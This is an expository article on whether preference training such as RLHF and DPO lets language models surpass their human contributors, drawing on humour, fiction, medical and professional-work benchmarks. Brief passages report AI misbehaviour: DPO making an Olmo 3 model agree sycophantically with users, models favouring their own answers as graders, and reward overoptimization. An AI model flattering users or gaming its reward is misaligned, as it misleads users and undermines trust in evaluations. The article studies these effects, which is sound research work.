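Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two captions' scores. If both are 0.05, the ratings must differ by at least 0.21 points.

The researchers tested the models on 91 other contests. Each model wrote ten captions per cartoon, and a judge compared these with ten human captions from a given part of the ranking. In the "overall" test, GPT-4 Turbo decided which group was funnier as a whole. In the "best caption" test, GPT-4o picked the funniest caption from each group and compared the two. The table gives the models' win rates, in percent.

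| Source of captions | Overall, against top 10 | Overall, against median | Best caption, against top 10 | Best caption, against median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted only | 5 | 26 | 2 | 13 |
| Mistral, imitation | 4 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Mistral, best-of-n | 7 | 36 | 2 | 10 |
| Mistral, RLHF | 9 | 25 | 2 | 13 |
| Mistral, DPO | 9 | 31 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 87 | 43 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54 | 88 | 40 | 80 |

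Training Mistral to imitate human captions made it worse. A perfect imitator of randomly chosen captions should win about half its comparisons with median captions, but Mistral won 14%. The model was too weak to write as well as an ordinary entrant, so the quality of the human examples, which is the limit that preference training is supposed to remove, can't have been what held it back.

RLHF roughly offset the harm from imitation training. DPO did somewhat better, most clearly in the best-caption test. With only 91 cartoons, the smaller differences between the trained versions could be due to chance.

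RLHF raised the captions' reward-model scores, so the training did optimize its target despite the disappointing results. The reward model was also good enough for best-of-n to improve the overall win rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it ranks normal captions fairly well but makes mistakes on the unusual ones that reinforcement learning leads to. One badly chosen word can ruin a joke, so drift toward unusual captions does more harm here than similar drift would in a summary.

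GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did much better than any version of Mistral, although the researchers did not train them on the captions. So preference training on a huge set of ratings did not make up for starting with a small model. As in the persuasion study, the comparison can't show which part of the commercial models' training helped.

### A former cartoon editor's verdict

Human judges preferred the contest's best captions to Claude's, although Claude's 54% win rate appears to show the opposite. Six crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the human top ten 34% of the time, and a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor did so 1.6% of the time.

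Zhang and colleagues had also tested how well each judge could tell the top ten human captions from those ranked 1,000 to 1,009. The editor chose the top ten 94% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 77.5%, and crowd workers about 58%. The workers therefore preferred the lower-ranked captions about 42% of the time and the editor about 6%, both higher than the figures for Claude. The two tests may not have been set up identically, and the human samples were small, but the results suggest that people found Claude's captions no better than the ones ranked around 1,000th.

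That rank is in the top fifth of a typical contest, so Claude may have been better than most entrants. But GPT-4 Turbo chose Claude's captions over those in the lower-ranked group 82% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the human judgments. Language models may be biased toward the kind of joke that language models write.

The editor found the human captions better phrased and more concise, "even independent from being funny". If Claude's captions were noticeably wordier, he may have been able to identify them. The paper doesn't name the editor, but Bob Mankoff, who used to hold that job and founded the contest, co-wrote it.

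Newer methods produce captions that people find funnier than those from earlier methods, but it is unclear how they would do against contest winners. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people rated captions for funniness from 1 to 5. On cartoons from the *Humor in AI* dataset, the study's own method averaged 3.51, and the best of six other methods averaged 3.11. These scores can't be compared with the contest's own ratings, because the scale and the raters were different.

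### Recognizing a good caption

Models have improved faster at judging captions. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), the best model working from the image matched captions to cartoons with 62% accuracy when given five options, compared with 94% for people. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues brought a model close to expert level at a harder task, picking the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon.

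One caption in each pair came from the crowd's top ten and the other from ranks 1,000 to 1,009. With a carefully chosen prompt, GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked caption 67.3% of the time. The researchers corrected mistakes in the cartoon descriptions and had another model, o1-preview, explain each joke, and both changes helped a little. Telling the model to judge as a particular kind of person made little difference, and telling GPT-4o to judge as Mankoff made none.

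The big gain came from training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs to predict which caption the crowd had ranked higher, which is the job of a reward model. It reached 82.4% accuracy. They then gave some of the test contests to five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts from the contest's world:

| Judge | Top 10 against ranks 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
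|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained on comparisons | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Mankoff, the best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

According to one caption in the paper, the model outperforms the best expert, but the figures and the main text put it slightly below Mankoff. The margins of error are too wide to determine which is better. The experts judged captions from only 50 contests, and on the easier pairs Mankoff's lead is about as large as its standard error. Some other human baselines are even smaller. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), participants answered 15 questions per task, so one answer changes a person's score by almost 7 percentage points. The expert in that study was also a member of the research team.

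"Expert level" here means predicting which captions this particular crowd liked. The model trained on the crowd's rankings, while the experts chose the caption they found funnier, so an expert who disagreed with the crowd for good reasons would lose points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their model could help another model write better captions by selecting among its attempts. That is plausible, but a judge that compares pairs accurately may still fail to find one excellent caption in a large group. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) uses the same ranking data to test this. A model has to find a top-ten caption among the ten ranked 1,000 to 1,009.

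Picking the best of several captions is much harder than picking the better of two, as a rough calculation shows. An accuracy of 82.4% on pairs means odds of 4.7 to 1 in favour of the better caption. If we extend the formula behind reward models to eleven captions, the chance of picking the best one is 4.7 / (4.7 + 10), or about 32%. For Mankoff's accuracy, it is about 37%, and for guessing, 9%. A writer who wants to win the contest also has to choose between captions that are all quite good, and both the model and the experts were much less accurate on those.

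So comparisons can teach a model a lot about what a crowd finds funny without making it much better at writing. But these two studies don't prove that judging is easier to teach than writing, because Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o while the writing experiments used a much smaller model.

### Editors' choices and crowd votes

Editors do not always choose the captions that the crowd likes best. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from 227 of the caption contests. For each contest, they compared the editors' three finalists with the 20 captions that the crowd had rated highest among the rest.

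This design doesn't show how often the editors overruled the crowd. Even if they always chose the crowd's top three, 20 highly rated captions would be left over. The editors also see the ratings before they decide, so their judgment is not independent of the crowd's.

To study what each group seems to reward, Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which texts people had preferred in seven fields, including fiction, humour and mathematics. One model could use only explicit criteria, such as whether a joke sets up a false expectation and then reverses it. A fuller model could also learn directly from the texts. The researchers measured each model by the chance that it scored a preferred text above a less preferred one, where guessing gives 0.5.

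For upvotes on short stories posted to Reddit, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of what the full model had learned about readers' taste. For experts' "best of" lists, the two models scored the same. Across the fields, experts' selections tended to be the easiest to put into criteria and crowd votes the hardest.

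Editors' choices were often also the hardest for any model to predict. If the full model learned little about those choices, there was little for the explicit criteria to miss, so it would be premature to conclude that editors have simple tastes. Explicit criteria also captured about 85% of what the full model learned about upvotes on Reddit jokes, which suggests humour is less mysterious than the researchers had expected.

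For stories, though, the result supports training on people's choices over training on a written list of qualities. When the two models chose different stories from the same group, the full model chose the readers' favourite about 1.5 times as often as the other model did.

Spangher and colleagues also found an example of how such training can go wrong. An early test separated finalists from other captions almost perfectly, because the magazine's copies had curly quotation marks and the other entries did not. Once the researchers made the formatting uniform, a simple program using only the words could barely distinguish the finalists from the crowd's favourites, scoring about 0.55. A reward model trained on the original files might have learned mainly to reward curly quotation marks.

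### Fiction in the style of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models with human writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, and judged how well each captured the author's style and how good the writing was.

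The study tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with prompts that included examples, and also tested AI fine-tuned on individual authors' books. The readers were 28 people with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers.

- **Expert readers:** They preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to those by the trained writers.
- **General readers:** They also preferred the fine-tuned AI, and by a wider margin. The difference between the two groups was significant for both style and quality.

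Trained and general readers differed about passages from models that were only prompted, and they still differed after the models were fine-tuned. So a study of only general readers would have overstated how much trained readers liked the AI's writing.

This is one of the strongest results for AI in creative writing, but the extra training taught the models to imitate an author's published work. Companies used preference training in building the general chat models, but that can't explain the gains from the extra training on books.

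The result also doesn't show that a model can outdo the writers it imitates. The model imitated famous authors, but it beat other writers who were trying to sound like them. A model that learns from a Nobel laureate's prose may imitate it imperfectly and still write better than a good but less exceptional writer working in the same style. To show that the model had outdone its contributors, the researchers would have had to compare its passages with new ones by the famous authors.

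The writers also had the unusual task of imitating another author in 450 words. A skilled novelist may be much better in her own voice, and 450 words leave no room to develop a long plot or a character who changes. The study shows that fine-tuned AI can write very good short pastiche, but not that it can write a better novel.

Fine-tuning also removed the recognizable style of chat models. AI-detection programs flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Trained readers may be quicker to notice and dislike that style, in which case some of the improvement came from removing it.

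### Why the best entry is hard to beat

Jokes are difficult partly because individual judges disagree so much. Crowd workers picked a top-ten caption over one ranked around 1,000th only about 61% of the time. A reward model can average many people's choices, but a joke that most people find mildly amusing may still lose to one that some people love.

A contest also rewards a single excellent entry, while RLHF raises the average reward. A model can raise its average by dropping its worst captions without improving its best one. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n sampling. The overall win rate against median captions rose from 26% to 36%, but the best-caption win rate did not improve. They concluded that the reward model favoured a small set of captions that were good but not outstanding.

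The number of human attempts makes the gap larger. If the funniness of human captions follows a bell curve, the best of 6,000 would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Suppose a model's captions are one standard deviation funnier than people's on average, and vary just as much. Each of the model's captions would have an 84% chance of beating the median human caption, but the best of ten would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. If the model's captions varied half as much, the best of ten would be only about 1.8 above it.

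Real captions won't follow this curve exactly, but the calculation shows that a model could be funnier than almost every entrant and still lose to the winning caption. The people who wrote the top ten captions also wouldn't win every week. A direct comparison with the best human writers would give each writer and the model the same number of attempts at the same cartoons.

The calculation also shows why a loss of variety matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF made models' outputs less varied in ordinary writing tasks. Zhang's group also measured variety in the captions, using a score that is higher when the ten captions for a cartoon differ more in meaning. Human captions scored about 0.75, and the prompted Mistral model scored 0.53. Best-of-n lowered the model's score to 0.49, but RLHF raised it to 0.60 and DPO to 0.71.

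So preference training does not always reduce variety. The imitation step, which scored 0.58, had already produced most of the increase in variety seen with RLHF. For DPO, the researchers suggest that varied training data helped, since the preferred captions came from many people. Ordinary RLHF usually compares a model's own outputs, which may be much more alike.

Claude 3 Opus scored 0.68 and GPT-4o only 0.58, although GPT-4o's wording was at least as varied as that of the top human captions. GPT-4o apparently phrased similar jokes in many different ways. The comparison favors the humans, because each group of ten human captions probably came from nearly ten different people. One person writing ten captions for the same cartoon might also repeat herself.

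## Current assistants against professionals

Most of the models described so far are several generations old. OpenAI has built tests that compare newer assistants with professionals, first in medicine and then across 44 occupations. In the latest results, the best assistants mostly beat the professionals. The tests can't show how much of this advantage comes from preference training, because developers change many things from one model to the next.

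### Health advice and physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model being tested has to write the next reply in each. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things a good reply should include or avoid. Physicians wrote the rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the test, which has about 48,000 criteria in total.

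A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for telling the user to see a doctor today and 4 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 5 for recommending a particular drug. A reply that sends the user to a doctor but also recommends the drug earns 1 point out of 10.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some working alone and others trying to improve model replies. Those who worked alone scored lowest. Those given replies from September 2024 models were able to improve them. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians, who could no longer improve on the models' replies.

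OpenAI acknowledges that the physicians were doing an unfamiliar job, because doctors don't usually answer medical questions in a chat window. Rubrics also tend to favor replies that cover a lot. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 70% of which described content to include. A physician who gives brief, sensible advice could lose points on many of those criteria.

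GPT-4.1 graded the replies, including its own. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated OpenAI's check on a sample and got an average F1 score of 0.707, close to OpenAI's 0.709. But the check covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, while 85% of the criteria in the search-summary study each applied to only one conversation.

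A reply can score high and still contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a model insert one medical error into each of a set of replies by o3 and leave the rest of each reply unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet HealthBench's rubrics most often gave both versions the same score. Counting ties as half, they scored the original higher only 60% of the time. They were fairly good at detecting a failure to send a seriously ill patient for care, but they usually missed wrong doses, because nobody writing a rubric can list every wrong number in advance.

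Rubrics presumably miss errors in physicians' replies too, so it is unclear which side this favours. If the physicians made fewer of these missed errors than the models, their HealthBench scores would mostly not reflect it.

OpenAI has since published a harder test, HealthBench Professional, built around the work of clinicians. Physicians could take as long as they liked and search the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

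| Source of replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

About a third of the examples came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which probably made the test harder for the models than for people. But the rubrics are short. Farrow and colleagues counted about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, and found that the scores barely distinguished original replies from those with an inserted error.

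GPT-5.4 beat the physicians by 4.4 points. Putting the same model into a product with medical search and other tools added another 10.9. Most of the product's lead therefore came from something other than the model's training, although The Decoder notes that some of it may reflect how OpenAI built the test.

### Professional work in 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in fields such as law, nursing, film editing and sales management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has written instructions, often reference files, and a finished product by a professional, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

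For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's, without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed the source, since the work from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name.

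In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%.

The 47.6% includes ties, so an even match would score somewhat above 50%. Newer models score well above that. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By OpenAI's figures, the professional's work was better than GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons.

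It matters who grades the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers cite evidence that models favour their own answers. The researchers still recommend human graders.

The tasks also leave out much professional work. The instructions supply all the context, and nobody has to ask a client what she wants. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

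A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are either. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

### Formatting and accuracy

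Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was especially good at appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. On tasks that called only for plain text, it did better than Claude.

The researchers fixed some of the formatting problems just by telling GPT-5, in its prompt, to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

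Experts are right to mark down a document full of black squares, since a client couldn't use it. But fixing the squares doesn't make the model better at law or accounting. A statistical correction for format could help show how much of Claude's lead over GPT-5 came from appearance.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra analysed business material better than its predecessor but presented it less well. On the company's adapted version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between them. Poorer presentation may explain the lower score, though the scores for analysis and presentation come from a different test.

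### Many kinds of training at once

Changes other than preference training could have contributed to the rise from GPT-4o's 12.5% to GPT-5.5's 84.9%. Developers have built larger base models, and they now also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests.

Rubrics are now also used to train models. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that Gunjal and colleagues raised a model's HealthBench score by using weighted rubric criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model that does well on HealthBench may therefore have learned from rubrics rather than from comparisons. Farrow and colleagues warn that this training won't penalize errors that the rubrics miss, and they cite a 2026 study in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

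OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that their feedback is turned into rubrics for evaluating later responses. If OpenAI also trains on those rubrics, physicians are among the model's contributors, but they supply lists of requirements as well as choices between answers.

The preferences may also come from an AI. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) trained two copies of a small Google model to summarize Reddit posts, using the dataset from OpenAI's 2020 study. One copy learned from the human comparisons and the other from a larger language model's choices between the same kinds of summaries. Human judges preferred the first copy's summaries to the supervised model's 73% of the time, and the second copy's 71% of the time. When the judges compared the two copies directly, they chose each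 equally often.

Judges also preferred summaries from the model trained on human comparisons to the posters' own 80% of the time, and those from the model trained on AI comparisons 79% of the time. So the comparisons did not have to come from people on the task that produced the first clear win over human writing. The AI that made the comparisons had been trained on human text and instruction-tuned, but it had not been through reinforcement learning.

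### What a fair test would hold fixed

Researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in the preference stage before crediting that stage with a win over professionals. Both versions would need the same base model and supervised fine-tuning. They would also need the same prompts, because a better prompt alone raised GPT-5's score on GDPval by about 5 points. The amount of computation used to answer, including the tools and number of attempts, would have to match too, because GPT-5 also did better with more time to reason. The same professionals would then judge both versions' work against the same human work.

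HealthBench and GDPval compare finished products, so neither meets these conditions. Some research groups publish results from before and after preference training, but those results come from automatic tests.

The best-known example is Tülu 3, a set of training data and methods that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. The training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues ran the first two stages with Tülu 3's data on two small base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested each model before and after DPO under the same settings. The scores are percentages.

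| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.3 | 63.5 | +1.2 | 72.4 | 73.1 | +0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 28.1 | 29.0 | +0.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 | +0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.4 | 29.6 | +1.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.8 | +9.9 | 51.6 | 54.5 | +2.8 |
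| ARC-C (school science) | 55.0 | 57.9 | +3.0 | 59.2 | 60.3 | +1.1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 38.6 | 40.5 | +1.9 | 47.9 | 48.1 | +0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 43.3 | 41.9 | −1.3 | 48.2 | 47.2 | −1.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.4 | 64.9 | +4.4 | 60.9 | 62.7 | +1.9 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 76.4 | 75.3 | −1.1 | 73.2 | 73.0 | −0.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.5 | 80.4 | +7.9 | 68.1 | 78.0 | +10.0 |
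| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 79.5 | +3.3 | 71.3 | 76.8 | +5.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.1 | 22.7 | +10.6 | 36.2 | 43.1 | +6.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57.9 | 67.2 | +9.3 | 72.7 | 80.5 | +7.8 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 43.3 | 46.4 | +3.1 | 55.9 | 61.8 | +6.0 |
| Average | 50.1 | 54.0 | +3.9 | 56.6 | 59.6 | +3.0 |

The preference stage hardly changed the scores on the three tests that depend most on knowledge. The models improved much more at following instructions, competition maths and programming. They may have learned new methods, or they may have become more careful about showing their steps and giving the answer in the required form. Comparing them with repeated sampling from the earlier model would help distinguish these explanations.

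Llama's programming gain also looks less impressive on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval but checks each program more thoroughly. Llama improved by only 3.1 points on HumanEval+, about a third of its gain on the original test.

The choice of preference data made a large difference. Djuhera and colleagues tried four other datasets in place of Tülu 3's, and the average gain for Llama ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 points. HelpSteer, which relies on human ratings, added only 0.4. HelpSteer is small and over a third of its prompts are mediocre or poor, so this result doesn't show that human preferences are worse than AI ones. Because the gains varied so much between datasets, a result for "the preference stage" applies only to the particular set of comparisons used.

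Most of Tülu 3's comparisons did not come from people either, since its developers had GPT-4o rate the answers. The same is true of the laboratory's later Olmo 3 models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs used in Olmo 3's preference stage, a simple rule labelled another 125,000, and 10,000 came from synthetic conversations.

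### Credit depends on the later stages

The value of the preference stage also depends on what comes after it. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the final stage, reinforcement learning on checked answers, further improved the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. The reported gains may be slightly overstated, because the developers chose the final version partly by its MATH and IFEval scores.

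*Olmo 3* (2025) applied this kind of reinforcement learning to two versions of a model, only one of which had been through the preference stage. That version did better overall, but the two scored about the same on tests that the reinforcement learning directly targeted.

Suppose a model scores 50 after supervised fine-tuning, 60 after the preference stage, and 75 after reinforcement learning. If it would have reached 74 without the preference stage, that stage adds 10 points before reinforcement learning but only 1 point to the finished model. A table of scores after each stage would show the 10-point gain but not the 1-point contribution, which is the figure needed to explain why finished assistants beat professionals.

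*Olmo 3* gives some evidence that the preference stage can do what imitation can't, since learning from the contrast between better and worse answers still helped after further imitation had stopped helping. But the stage can also make a model more sycophantic. In the sycophancy study, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went along with users when it shouldn't have more than twice as often after DPO as before, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo this.

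Researchers could give GDPval tasks to an open model before and after its preference stage and have professionals grade the results. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review of one product costs $86, so grading both versions on the scale of their study could cost about $340,000. The small models in these experiments would also be a poor choice. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals, so a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters might lose almost all of them both before and after the preference stage.

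## How a model can outdo the people who trained it

A model that learned everything from people can still do better work than they did, and there are four main ways this can happen. It can leave out mistakes that people make only some of the time. It can make many attempts and keep the best. It can learn from the combined judgment of many people, which is usually more reliable than one person's. It can also extend a pattern beyond the best example it has seen. Some of these are possible without comparisons, and all have limits.

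### Leaving out mistakes

Suppose a contributor's answers usually deserve 7 out of 10, but one in five deserves only a 2, because she was tired or misread the question. Her average is 6, and a model that imitated her perfectly would have the same average.

Preference training makes the bad answers less likely, because judges reject them. If only the 7s remain, the model beats her in a fifth of comparisons and ties in the rest. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate is 60%, slightly better than the models did against paid writers in the WebGPT and Anthropic studies. But this model would never write anything better than her usual answer.

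Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a model can outperform the people whose games it learned from, even without preference training. They trained small language models on records of chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models learned to predict how a game record continues, without being given ratings, rules or a picture of the board.

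The researchers prove that exact imitation isn't enough to outperform the best player in the training data. If several players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator makes each move as often as the group does, so its expected performance is the group's average, which can't be higher than the best player's. To do better, the model needs a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing an output. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move with the probability it has learned, while close to 0 it nearly always makes the most probable move.

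Suppose that in some position every player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen different mistakes, each less common than the right move. A model that imitates them perfectly also plays the right move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it plays the right move every time, because it always picks the players' most common move, as if they had voted.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the model improves mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

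A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were not varied enough, and found less variety in that dataset. A vote removes mistakes only when players make different ones. If most players make the same bad move in a position, a low temperature makes the model play it every time. The researchers also say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

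Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for all the models in their final human evaluations, but the large supervised model still won only 43% of its comparisons with the Reddit posters' summaries. One possible reason low temperature wasn't enough is that choosing the most probable word at each step is quite different from voting on whole summaries. Training on comparisons can also remove mistakes that most demonstrators make, provided the judges notice them, whereas a vote among demonstrators can't.

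### Choosing among attempts

Preference training can also make a model's rare good outputs common. The penalized reward used in RLHF shows how far this can go. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing output y, and p(y) the trained model's. Training tries to maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The best choice of p is the one that DPO relies on,

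q(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, solve for r(y) and put the result into the two sums above. The p₀ terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ q)

Z doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are identical, so the best p is q. Ideal training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

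Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 3 points above all the others. The probability of the excellent answer rises to about 17% with β at 1, and to about 80% with β at 0.5. But an answer that starts at one in a million rises only to about 20 in a million with β at 1, and 400 in a million with β at 0.5.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that under any finite limit on the KL divergence, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. An exact zero is rare, because language models give almost every possible text some probability. But in practice, reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes during training, and the model may never write an answer with a one-in-a-million probability.

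For best-of-n, the divergence from the starting model has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by reward, and let u be the share of them that a given output beats. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n attempts lands at u with probability density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 attempts must all rank lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winners:

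KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second term appears because log u averages −1/n among winners. For n = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2.

The gain in quality depends on how well the judge recognizes quality. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. An imperfect judge sometimes picks an attempt that merely looks good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the judge's score is true quality plus independent random noise. The share of a high score that reflects true quality is

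Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

Suppose the noise has three times the variance of quality. The standard deviation of scores is then twice that of quality, and the winning score is about 4.7 of quality's standard deviations above the mean. Only a quarter of that lead comes from quality, so the gain is about 1.2 standard deviations. The correlation between score and quality is 0.5, and the gain is half of what a perfect judge would achieve. In general, the gain is proportional to the correlation.

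| Attempts | KL divergence | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain at correlation 0.5 | Largest possible gain at this divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The gains are in standard deviations. The last column comes from a limit proved by Aouad and colleagues: if quality is normally distributed, no method can gain more than √(2 × KL). Best-of-n with a perfect judge comes close to this limit.

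A model could beat its best contributor if a judge picks from many of its attempts. Suppose the model imitates a group of writers perfectly, and the best writer's work averages one standard deviation above the group's. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the attempt it picks from 64 will average 1.2 standard deviations above the group, slightly better than the best writer's typical work. A writer who averaged 1.5 above the group would still beat the model.

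Real judges may be worse than this. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat the imitation model's single attempts 68% of the time. In this simplified model, that implies a correlation of only about 0.3, although inconsistent human judges would also have lowered the win rate.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues report a divergence of 14 for their larger preference-trained model and 18 for the smaller one. Best-of-n would need about 3 million attempts to reach a divergence of 14. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the larger model's improvement was equivalent to selecting from far fewer than 3 million attempts.

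### When judging is easier than producing

It is a little puzzling that a separate reward model helps at all. The reward model is trained only on people's comparisons, so it can't contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons do, and DPO can train the language model on the same comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions. The most important condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

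They then compared the approaches using the Reddit summarization data and Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained one model with DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 summaries of each post written by the language model, and applied DPO to pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. GPT-4o, acting as judge, consistently picked the results of the second method. The reward model could also improve a language model already trained with DPO on the same human data.

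The researchers tested several explanations for the advantage. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so extra steps did not cause it. Nearly tripling the number of posts used with the reward model barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that more examples make the training problem easier.

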